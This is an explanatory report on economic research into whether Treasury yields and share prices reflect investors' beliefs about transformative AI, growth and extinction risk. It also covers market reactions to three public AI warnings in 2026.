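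The evidence is fairly strong for the three weeks on each side of a release that brought forecasts forward, and weaker for longer periods. Among all 30 releases, yields also tended to fall most around those that brought the forecast forward most, at least within the shorter period. Other financial news that happened to come out at the same time would not obviously produce that pattern.

Other news could still have moved yields. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing to buy safe bonds. Leaving out that or any other single date did not change the result much, but leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates made it statistically insignificant. The falls in long-term yields remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility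 and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random dates only from days such as Federal Reserve meetings or Treasury auctions.

It is odd that yields didn't rise when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these disappointing model releases may have been mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points around those 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. The models may have disappointed people who expected general AI very soon without making anyone doubt that it was coming.

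### Turning a fall in yields into beliefs

To convert the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi look at the real interest rate that investors can lock in today for lending that starts ten years from now. They chose this rate because AI may take about a decade to change growth. Compared with ordinary dates, it fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release. If impatience and uncertainty stay the same, the formula becomes

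−0.098 = *γ* × (change in *g*) + (change in *δ*)

With *γ* = 2, investors could have lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points without changing their estimate of extinction risk. They could also have kept their growth forecast and lowered their estimate of the yearly extinction risk by 0.098 points, or done some of both, such as lowering the growth forecast by 0.02 points and the risk estimate by 0.058 points.

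In this calculation, *δ* covers "bliss" as well as "doom". If AI made everything so plentiful that nobody needed money, a bond would be as useless as after extinction, so both prospects affect bond prices in the same way. Andrews and Farboodi can still check whether a change in *δ* explains all of the movement in prices. Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond costs $50 and an inflation-protected one costs $60. An extra 10% chance of extinction before they pay out reduces the prices to $45 and $54, so the ordinary bond still costs five-sixths as much as the other. But around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones. Something besides doom or bliss must have changed, probably expected inflation.

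Greater uncertainty among investors about long-run economic growth doesn't seem to explain the fall in interest rates either. That uncertainty would build up over time, so rates for the most distant years should have fallen most, but the fall was about the same for all years more than ten years ahead.

The changes in belief that this model implies are hard to accept when added up. Over 30 releases, investors would have cut their forecast of annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, most of the usual 2%, while the hyperscalers were multiplying their spending on data centres. Alternatively, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss would have fallen by 2.9 points. That estimate must have started at 2.9% or more, so in late 2022 investors would have seen at least about a 59% chance of one or the other within 30 years. Investors may have changed their minds back between releases,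 but it is likelier that the model leaves out something important.

Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious. Their first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered five labs and only the years 2023 and 2024, and estimated that the yearly chance of doom or bliss fell by 0.132 points per release. It concluded that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. When a later version came out, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". The 2026 version comes closer to answering yes. Andrews and Farboodi now argue that investors take transformative AI seriously, because releases move the prices of bonds not directly related to AI. But they say they can't tell from their data which beliefs changed.

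### How faster growth could lower yields

The formula treats all investors as one typical person, who gets richer when the economy grows. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares and other risky assets. People who keep their savings in safe bonds may expect their wages to suffer, so they save more. Maresca finds that growth could rise from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

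For example, suppose *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 2, ignoring extinction and uncertainty. If everyone's consumption grows by 5% a year, the interest rate is 11%. If the economy still grows by 5% but the people who buy bonds expect their own consumption to shrink by 0.5% a year, the rate is zero. In the second case, bond prices would reflect what bondholders expect for their own consumption and give very little information about the economy.

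Maresca's earlier work had predicted the opposite, with interest rates of up to 16% as people raced to invest before AI arrived. According to Blockworks, he says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Since theory allows for rates anywhere from 0% to 16%, there is good reason not to draw firm conclusions from bonds alone.

Ricardo Caballero of MIT also starts from unequal gains, but his explanation doesn't require anyone to become poorer. Rich people save a larger share of what they earn. If $100 billion a year of new income goes to people who save 40% of it instead of people who save 5%, total saving is $35 billion a year higher. The extra saving increases demand for bonds, which raises their prices and lowers their yields. Low interest rates help keep AI companies' valuations high, which makes their owners even richer.

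Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the same releases. This counts against Caballero's explanation, in which good news about AI makes investors feel richer, but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time, and much of the gain may have gone to their owners. The finding counts less against Maresca's model, in which investors demand a much higher return on shares. That can hold share prices down even when expected profits rise.

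Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), argue that faster growth makes the government's debt safer. Tax revenue rises with the economy, but much of public spending depends on how many people are old or on what Congress decides. According to official US budget estimates, if productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points a year less for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue much more than spending. Half a percentage point of extra growth would leave the debt at 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

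They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. (Elsewhere they give 101 basis points for the same case, so the figure is approximate.) In their analysis of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. If the 70-basis-point estimate is right, investors needed to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release to produce that fall. Thirty such releases would add roughly 0.4 points to expected growth, which is far easier to believe than a cut of 1.5 points.

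But if this were the main explanation, credit default swaps, which insure investors against an American default, should also have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year swaps, although five-year Treasury yields fell. Lustig and his co-authors could reply that governments more often reduce their debts through inflation than by refusing to pay, and default swaps don't cover inflation. But TIPS protect their owners against inflation, and their yields fell too. Congress might also spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

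AI could also raise yields in a more ordinary way, because companies borrow to build data centres. A Reuters columnist argued in May 2026 that this spending, which Goldman Sachs puts at $7.6 trillion over five years, was helping to push up long-term interest rates. PIMCO, which manages bond funds and would profit from being right, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that cautious saving and better public finances could instead lower rates for some years. Both could be right about different things, since years of borrowing can raise the general level of yields even if each new model lowers them for a few weeks.

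### Why free models may have the opposite effect

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases from late 2022 to August 2025. By 15 trading days after a release, 30-year Treasury yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points if the model was closed and risen by 11 to 15 if it was open-weight. The average effect across both kinds was close to zero.

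Releases may therefore have changed yields much less overall than the 30 closed models suggest, and the implausibly large totals for growth and extinction risk may come partly from leaving out open-weight releases. The rise in yields after open-weight releases is the less certain part of the result, because in some tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the general trend. The evidence that yields moved differently after the two kinds of release is stronger.

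He also divided the models by quality, by distance from the best model of the time, by country of origin and by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, but none of these mattered consistently. With five ways of dividing 47 models, one could easily show a gap by luck. He puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at below 0.01, so it stays below 0.05 even after multiplying by five to allow for this. His finding that forecasts made no consistent difference conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, that yields fell mainly when forecasts moved earlier. Their result held, though with less statistical significance, when they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which make open-weight models. The samples are too small to show who is right.

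If the gap is real, safer public debt is probably not the whole explanation, because a free model that speeds up growth should also raise tax revenue. Maresca's explanation fits better, since a closed model concentrates the gains in a few companies, while a free one may spread them to the people who buy bonds. Businesses may also borrow more when they can build their own systems on free models. Another possibility is that investors fear open-weight models more, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release, and a higher risk of extinction would raise yields. Björkegren's data fit all three of these explanations.

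### What a warning would do to yields

When OpenAI releases a better model, investors learn about its abilities, its price and how fast the company is moving, and perhaps a little about its dangers, but a warning may contain nothing new about what AI can do. The fall in yields around model releases is therefore not evidence that warnings calm investors or that investors ignore them.

Even a persuasive warning might be hard to detect in bond prices. If it raised investors' estimate of the chance of extinction over 30 years from 10% to 11%, the 30-year yield would rise by less than four basis points. Other reactions could easily offset that rise by lowering yields. Investors might lower their growth forecasts if they expected politicians to respond by slowing AI down, or buy Treasury bonds for safety if they feared a catastrophe short of extinction. An unchanged yield after a warning, such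 as the one that moved markets on 14 September 2026, would therefore be as ambiguous as an unchanged share price.

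## Share prices: statistical studies of whether AI risk is priced

Shares have one advantage over Treasury bonds as evidence. Economists can compare thousands of companies, some of which AI threatens much more than others, instead of guessing what the whole market would otherwise have done.

A risk is priced if investors demand a higher average return for owning shares that do badly when the risk rises. Suppose investors expect a carmaker and a supermarket each to pay $100 a share in a year and then close. The carmaker tends to do badly in recessions, when many shareholders have lost their jobs and need the money most. Investors might therefore pay only $91 for its share, an average return of about 10%, but $95 for the supermarket's, a return of about 5%. The extra five points are the premium for recession risk. Investors demand no such premium for the risk of a fire at one factory, because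 someone who owns shares in a thousand companies would hardly notice it.

When investors start to worry about a risk, the prices of exposed shares fall, and people who buy afterwards earn a higher average return. Researchers use event studies to detect the fall and factor tests to detect the higher returns that follow.

### Testing for a premium with newspaper articles

A factor test starts with a series of numbers that tracks a risk, such as the daily amount of news about it. Economists then estimate each share's beta, which is how much its price tends to move when the series rises unexpectedly. They buy the fifth of shares with the highest betas, bet against the fifth with the lowest, and see what the combination earns over the following month. Alpha is the part of that return that known patterns, such as a rise in the whole market, don't explain. If the combination earns 1.2% in a month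 and known patterns account for 0.9%, its alpha is 0.3%.

If the news is bad for investors, this alpha should be negative, because shares with high betas rise when the danger grows. They work like insurance, so investors accept a lower average return on them.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, ran such tests with 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and a word such as "danger" or "crisis". These made up 0.3% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.7% in 2025. A program sorted them into 18 topics by the words they had in common, and Shen kept the 14 topics in which at least a quarter of the sampled articles really discussed harm from AI. She then compared the vocabulary of each topic with the seven kinds of danger in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Only four kinds matched any of the topics:

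- privacy and security, which covers leaks of personal data and attacks on AI systems
- misinformation, including the loss of a shared sense of what is true
- malicious use, from fraud and propaganda to weapons that could cause mass harm
- social, economic and environmental harm, such as lost jobs, inequality and the electricity used by data centres.

Extinction is not among the risks Shen measures. The catalogue puts AI that pursues its own goals under system safety and failures, a category that matched none of the topics. The sample does include articles about extinction, such as one on a "Godfather of AI" who fears it, but they probably ended up in a topic about AI models and researchers that the method counts as 71% malicious use and 29% privacy. Mass-casualty weapons fall under malicious use, for which Shen found no reliable premium. However, that series also includes drone warfare in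 Ukraine and a topic about schools and universities, so the result is weak evidence about whether investors fear an engineered plague.

Only exposure to misinformation news was robustly priced. The combination of high-beta and low-beta shares earned an alpha of 0.49% to 0.57% a month (roughly 6% to 7% a year), depending on which known patterns Shen removed. She also tested each month whether the betas of about 3,700 companies predicted their returns in the next month. Misinformation betas did so in all 30 versions of the test, and the other three kinds in none. The versions use largely the same data, so they amount to far fewer than 30 separate confirmations.

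The alpha is positive, whereas it would be negative if investors simply feared misinformation. Shen interprets a rise in the series mostly as a sign that the rules for AI are becoming clearer, because the series comes from a single topic whose most common words include "election", "policy" and "government", and it peaked around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Shares with high betas would then do badly when the rules become less certain, and investors would want a premium for that risk.

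This is plausible, and Kris Shen also argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025) that uncertainty about AI regulation raises the returns investors expect. But Patti Shen, who wrote the newspaper study, worked out her explanation after seeing which series mattered. If she is right, her main finding is more about politics than about danger from AI. It also comes from data that end in November 2022, before most investors had thought much about AI's dangers.

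The main statistical weakness is that the betas hardly last. The gap in beta between the top and bottom fifths was 0.092 over the three months used for sorting, but only 0.004 in the next month, when the returns were measured. The drop suggests that the sorting picked up a lot of noise. Before adjusting for known patterns, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month, which could easily be due to chance (t = 1.52; the usual threshold is about 2).

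### Companies that handle AI badly

An event study estimates how a share would have moved without the event. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 2% after an event, the share should rise 2.4%. If the share rises only 1%, its abnormal return is −1.4%. Economists add up the abnormal returns over several days and compare the total with totals around ordinary dates or for other companies.

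Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, used this method to study companies that use AI but do not build it. They had in mind data breaches, discrimination lawsuits and similar disasters, which are rare but expensive. In their model, a company's chance of such a disaster is

*p* = *p*₀ + *η* × *z* × (1 − *s*)²

where *p*₀ is the chance without AI, *z* is how much AI the company uses, *s* is how well it manages social risks (both from 0 to 1), and *η* is how dangerous AI is. Suppose *p*₀ is zero, *η* is 10% and the company uses AI as much as possible. Its chance of disaster is 6.4% if *s* is 0.2, but 2.5% if *s* is 0.5 and only 0.4% if *s* is 0.8. Most of the danger is therefore at badly managed companies. Their shares should be cheaper both because they will lose more money on average and because investors want a premium for the risk.

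Ceccarelli and Wang measured management using ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Companies with higher scores in October 2022 had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches over the next two years. The fifth of companies with the lowest scores had abnormal returns of −2.9% over about two weeks around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the fifth with the highest scores had abnormal returns of 1.0%. The link between scores and returns was much stronger among the 17% of companies most exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy.

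Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts more for low-scoring companies. But for these companies, options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive, which suggests that investors were more worried about disasters. This effect was not clearly stronger for companies with high exposure to AI.

The release gave investors news about AI's abilities as well as its risks. On the same day, the chairman of the Federal Reserve also said that interest rates might soon rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. Other news that day could explain the whole result only if it particularly affected badly rated companies with high AI exposure, but a study of one date can't rule that out.

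Ceccarelli and Wang therefore looked at a second date, 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed Sam Altman. News reports linked the decision to disagreements about safety. Over three days, companies with scores one standard deviation higher had returns about 0.5 percentage points higher, and the difference was again larger for companies with high AI exposure. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a warning, because the news contained little about new abilities. Investors may still have been reacting to chaos at an important supplier.

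The evidence for a lasting premium is less convincing. Among companies with high AI exposure, buying the worst-rated fifth and betting against the best-rated fifth earned about 55% over 2023 and 2024, while the same trade among other companies earned 16%. The daily alpha of 0.08% to 0.09% comes to more than 20% a year, several times what shares have usually earned over safe bonds. If investors had wanted an extra 20% a year for two years, prices should have dropped by about a third at the start, but the relative fall in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release was only 4%. Most of the 55% probably came from something else, such as luck or unexpectedly good profits. Ceccarelli and Wang don't claim to have found a new priced risk.

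A data breach at one company is also much like the factory fire, because shareholders can protect themselves by owning many companies. The model assumes that they want a premium for bearing the risk anyway. That assumption would make more sense if AI caused failures at many companies at once, but the study doesn't test whether it does.

### Bank shares and AI breakthroughs

Banks use AI and also lend to companies and workers whom AI might ruin. For *Good AI, bad for banks?*, a 2025 paper presented at the European Systemic Risk Board, Kerbl asked a small panel of experts to name the biggest positive surprises in AI over five years. They chose GPT-3.5, GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Kerbl estimated how bank shares had moved with the market in the three months before each release, then used this to calculate their abnormal returns over the next 15 trading days.

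American banks showed no clear reaction, and neither did large European ones on most days. Small European banks did worse than expected after all four releases, and their combined fall was statistically significant on some of the 15 days (p < 0.01).

Four events are a very small sample, and one was badly timed for a study of banks. GPT-4 came out during the March 2023 banking crisis, five days before UBS agreed to take over the failing Credit Suisse. It was also the only release that, considered individually, was followed by a statistically significant fall in the shares of small European banks.

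To avoid relying on a few dates, Kerbl used Nvidia's share price as a daily measure of progress in AI. When Nvidia rose by 1%, European bank shares rose by an extra 0.02% and American ones hardly moved. But Nvidia's shares can fall on news of progress. They lost 17% in one day in January 2025, when investors took in how cheaply DeepSeek had built its model, which was one of the four breakthroughs. Both parts of the study are about progress in AI, so neither can show how bank shares would react to a warning.

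### Finding shocks that are specific to AI

*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) uses share prices to identify important dates, because a researcher who chooses the dates may miss some that mattered. It covers 15 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, from 2004 to 2024. Campos-Martins first removed the part of each share's daily movement that the market and the average AI share could explain. If many of the remaining movements were unusually large on the same day, in either direction, something had probably affected all the companies at once.

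That method also picks up shocks from pandemics and elections. Campos-Martins therefore added funds covering every sector of the S&P 500, estimated the shocks that hit all of them, and removed those from the AI shares. The remaining shocks common to the AI companies should be specific to AI. She links them to acquisitions, regulation and new products, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in the summer of 2020.

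Those links are loose, and Campos-Martins says that matching news was hard to find. Some of the largest shocks look like ordinary company results. One falls on 25 July 2013, when Facebook's shares rose by almost 30% after it reported earnings, and another on 17 July 2015, when Google's rose by about 16% after its own earnings report. Oddly, IBM and Cisco also react most to the supposed AI shocks, while Nvidia hardly reacts and Tesla not at all. She calls the zeros surprising and plans to refine the method. Even a refined method would measure the size of price moves, which good news can cause as well as bad. It would not show whether investors earn a premium for the risk.

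### Why fear could make AI shares more expensive

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that one kind of fear about AI could raise the price of AI shares rather than lower it. If AI suddenly became able to do most people's work, the economy would grow but wages would suffer, and much of the gain would go to founders and early investors whose stakes the public can't buy. AI companies on the stock market would also gain, so workers who owned their shares would have more money when they badly needed it. People who fear that AI will make them poorer might therefore buy AI shares as insurance and pay extra for them.

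In Chen's main example, the economy's total consumption jumps by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. Dividends grow 3.2-fold for AI shares and 1.2-fold for other shares. The table gives share prices as multiples of the yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of the jump | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
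|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With no chance of a jump, both kinds of share would sell for about 9.5 times their dividend. If the jump left the household's consumption unchanged, AI shares would sell for no more than about 12 times their dividend, even though their dividends would grow just as much. Most of the rise from 9.5 to 26.5 therefore comes from the value of AI shares as insurance.

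The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence that many people buy AI shares for this reason. They may simply expect large profits. If people bought AI shares mainly as insurance, the shares should earn less than others on average, and so far they have earned more. But they could still earn more while fear was growing, so past returns don't settle the question. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that Nvidia's shares moved little around model releases is also some evidence against strong demand for such insurance.

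The numbers are only illustrations. S&P 500 shares actually sell for around 100 times their dividends, far above any ratio in the table. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen wrote the preface and admits several errors there, including one in a proposition about when households would rather block AI than live with a risk they can't insure.

### Why extinction can hardly be priced

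Investors demand a premium for a risk that makes shares pay poorly when people badly need money. With γ = 4, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to somebody whose consumption has halved, and its value keeps rising as people get poorer. After extinction, a dollar is worth nothing because nobody is left to spend it. Investors could therefore demand a large premium for the risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, but they have no reason to demand one for the risk of extinction. In Chen's table, extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares only because it makes them less likely to pay out.

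Switching from AI shares to farmland would not help either. If an AI company and a farm would each pay $100 a share next year and investors want an 8% return, each share costs $92.59. A 10% chance of extinction before then lowers both prices to $83.33.

Event studies and factor tests would not detect a risk of extinction even if every investor believed in it. Both methods compare shares with each other or with the market, so they remove any change that affects all shares equally. If a warning convinced everyone that extinction was 10% likely and every share fell by 10%, the average abnormal return would be zero. An AI company's shares can still fall further than others after such a warning, but the extra fall would have to come from something that matters to investors if humanity survives, such as new regulation, a smaller disaster or other investors selling.

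## What share prices did after two public warnings in 2026

Twice in 2026, American shares fell on the Monday after a widely read warning about AI. The February warning was a piece of fiction in which AI works so well that it wrecks the economy. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. The main share indices didn't fall far either time, but some companies' shares fell much more than others, which gives a clue to what investors feared.

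### How AI's success causes a crisis in the Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February 2026 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo to investors from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. In the scenario, nothing goes wrong with the AI itself. No system escapes human control, and nobody uses one to build a weapon.

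The trouble starts with software, when companies discover that AI coding tools let them build programs they used to rent. Even a company that doesn't build its own can threaten to do so and get a 30% discount. Software firms that charge for each user also lose revenue from layoffs, because a customer that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. To protect their profits, the software firms lay off their own staff and spend the savings on AI.

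AI assistants also start to shop for people. They compare every delivery service for every order, so DoorDash loses the customers who used it out of habit. The assistants pay with stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, to avoid card fees of 2% to 3%. This hurts Visa, Mastercard and American Express.

In the scenario, a fall in consumer spending doesn't slow the investment boom as it normally would, because companies pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI spending has quadrupled, although its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. The people it laid off buy less, so other companies lose sales and replace more of their own staff. By the middle of 2027 the economy is in recession.

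Debt turns the recession into a financial crisis. Investment firms such as KKR and Apollo have made large loans to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. These loans are private credit, meaning they come from investment funds instead of banks. When the software companies default, some of the losses fall on life insurers that manage people's retirement savings. Then laid-off professionals struggle to pay their mortgages. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year now earns $45,000 driving for Uber. Lenders had checked such borrowers carefully, and the mortgages were sound when they were issued.

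### The trading on 23 February

On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 1.1%. The table shows closing figures for some of the companies that lost most, taken from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) and, for Mastercard and Visa, from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

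| Company | Business | Named in the scenario? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Computers and software | No | −13.1% |
| Datadog | Software | No | −11.3% |
| CrowdStrike | Computer security | No | −9.9% |
| KKR | Private equity and credit | Yes | −8.9% |
| Capital One | Credit cards | Yes | −8.8% |
| American Express | Credit cards | Yes | −7.2% |
| Ares | Private equity and credit | No | −7.0% |
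| Mastercard | Payments | Yes | −5.8% |
| Visa | Payments | Yes | −4.5% |

The three biggest losers in the table don't appear in the scenario. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) reports that IBM had its worst day since October 2000 after Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, could help modernise COBOL systems. COBOL is an old programming language that many banks and governments still run on IBM's mainframe computers, and updating it used to take teams of consultants years. By that evening IBM had lost 27% since the start of February, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), so more than half of the loss came before the scenario. CrowdStrike and other security companies fell for the second trading day in a row, after Anthropic added a security feature to the same tool. Both announcements were about what AI can do, rather than warnings about it.

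The scenario mentions KKR, but the firm's shares were already falling. Blue Owl, a large private lender, had frozen withdrawals from one of its funds the week before, and *Wall Street slips on losses in financials, tech* (Dikshit and Chauhan, 2026) reported sharp falls for KKR, Apollo and Ares on 19 February. The following Monday, Ares, which the scenario does not mention, fell nearly as much as KKR. Finviz's *Banks, Asset Manager Stocks Plunge On Private Credit Panic* attributes that day's losses among such firms to Blue Owl.

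President Trump had also raised his latest tariff on imports from 10% to 15% over the weekend. CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) gives the tariffs about as much weight as AI in explaining the fall. Some companies that rely on imports lost 4% to 6%.

The scenario's effect is clearest in the shares of payment and delivery companies. DoorDash and Uber each fell by at least 4% that week, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*. The scenario gave specific reasons to sell these shares, while Blue Owl and COBOL have little to do with food delivery. If American Express shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%, the fall in the S&P 500 explains only 1.2 points of the company's 7.2% loss. Worries about private credit may explain some of the rest, since other lenders fell too.

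A Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor called the market's dip perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". "Partly" seems right, because the S&P 500 had fallen further on 12 February, ten days before the scenario was published. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that fear of AI had pushed the index down 1.6% that day. According to Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, Peter Williams of 22V Research told investors that the scenario had catalysed existing fears.

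Trading was unusually heavy around 24 February, both in the most exposed shares and in others. Among the 31 companies examined in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), the logarithm of trading volume was about 0.73 above normal for companies that sell technology services and 0.70 above normal for the comparison group. Volume was therefore roughly double its normal level in both groups, which makes heavy trading that week poor evidence of a reaction to AI in particular.

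The scenario was fiction and contained no new facts about any company. Investors may have sold because they hadn't thought the chain of events through before, or because they expected others to sell. Heath Terry, an analyst at Citi, told Bloomberg that few investors had strong convictions about AI, so a doomsday scenario was enough to make some of them sell. If he is right, the fall reflected investors' uncertainty more than the scenario's merits. By 14 September the S&P 500 was 11% higher than at the close on 23 February, though that doesn't show whether the payment companies recovered.

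### How economists answered

Most economists who replied thought the scenario broke basic rules of economics. They objected mainly to "Ghost GDP", Citrini Research's term for output that appears in official statistics but never reaches ordinary people. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that every dollar of output is income for someone. If AI does the work of 10,000 office workers, the AI's owners receive the income and either spend it or save it, and their savings can pay for investment. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) makes the same objection, arguing that total output can't rise while consumption, investment, government spending and net exports all fall, because output is the sum of the four.

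But this doesn't rule out a recession. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from workers who spend 90% of their income to shareholders who spend 40%. Consumption falls by $50 billion. Output holds up if companies borrow the extra savings and invest another $50 billion, or if the government borrows and spends them. If nobody does, businesses sell less and output falls. The scenario's fall in GDP, which starts in 2027, is therefore consistent with the accounting. The disagreement is about whether investment and government policy would fill the gap. Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research thought they could, since the Federal Reserve still had room to cut interest rates.

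Critics also described forces that would slow the feedback loop, which Citrini Research said had "no natural brake". Citadel Securities argues that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now. That demand would push up the price of computing, and companies would keep employing people wherever AI cost more. Albrecht adds that cheaper services leave customers with more money for other things. When cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

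Albrecht also argues from comparative advantage that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at programming and 10 times as good at caring for patients. If the AI provides the care a person gives in an hour, it gives up programming that would take a person 10 hours. A person providing the same care gives up only one hour of programming, so more gets done if people provide some of the care. This shows that people would have useful work, but not that it would pay well. Albrecht accepts that wages could fall in some jobs, and lower wages would be enough to cause the scenario's mortgage crisis.

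The strongest objection is probably that the scenario moves too fast. Citadel Securities found that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was steady, and neither looks like the start of mass replacement. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago said the scenario had large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". However, Citadel's figures described early 2026, and most of the scenario's damage comes in 2027 and 2028.

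A slower version of the scenario has better support. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period around the start of the 19th century when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. AI could cause a similar pause without a crash. That would hurt companies that sell to well-paid workers, so investors who sold American Express shares didn't have to expect 10% unemployment.

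Kashyap's comment came from a poll of finance professors, reported in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. They were asked whether a productivity boom from AI would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. The professors were much less sure than the critics, perhaps because they were asked about share prices, while the critics were writing about the whole economy. Cheaper office work raises a company's profits if it can keep the savings, but lowers them if competitors cut their prices.

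### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that some people in the field thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Two of his former colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026).

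AI shares don't seem to have reacted much. Two days later, Fortune mentioned no fall. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) says that the stock market and the debate about existential risk "finally connected" only on the following Monday. This is indirect evidence, and a fall of 1% or 2% could easily have gone unnoticed, especially as high inflation figures came out that Friday.

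A weak reaction would make sense even if investors believed Coxon, because no share would protect them against extinction and a researcher who has left a company can't change how many chips it buys. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, but investors may have thought it had little chance of passing. They may also have heard such warnings too often to learn anything from another one.

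Coxon's case also shows why the two Mondays are a biased sample. They attracted attention because prices moved, while a warning that doesn't move the market rarely gets into the financial news. The two Mondays can therefore show that warnings sometimes move share prices, but not how often. To estimate the usual effect of a warning, economists would need to list warnings without looking at prices and include all of them in an event study.

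### Amodei's call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for stronger safety measures and slower development of new models, in response to alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks. Sam Altman and other AI leaders quickly backed him, and some proposed that governments should impose a slowdown. Amodei had changed his position since January, when he called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". Unlike Coxon, he and Altman control how fast two frontier labs develop their models.

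On Monday 14 September Nvidia closed 3.3% lower and AMD fell 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Micron and Sandisk, which make memory and storage chips, lost about 5%. In Europe, ASML, which makes machines that chip makers need, fell 6%. The S&P 500 closed down 0.48%. It falls at least that much about once a week in an ordinary year.

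Several of the day's most widely quoted figures are from the morning, and some changed before the close. When Roytburg published her article just before 11:30 a.m., AMD was down between 5% and 6% and an index of chip makers was down almost 6%. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported a 1% slide in the Nasdaq, which closed only 0.56% lower.

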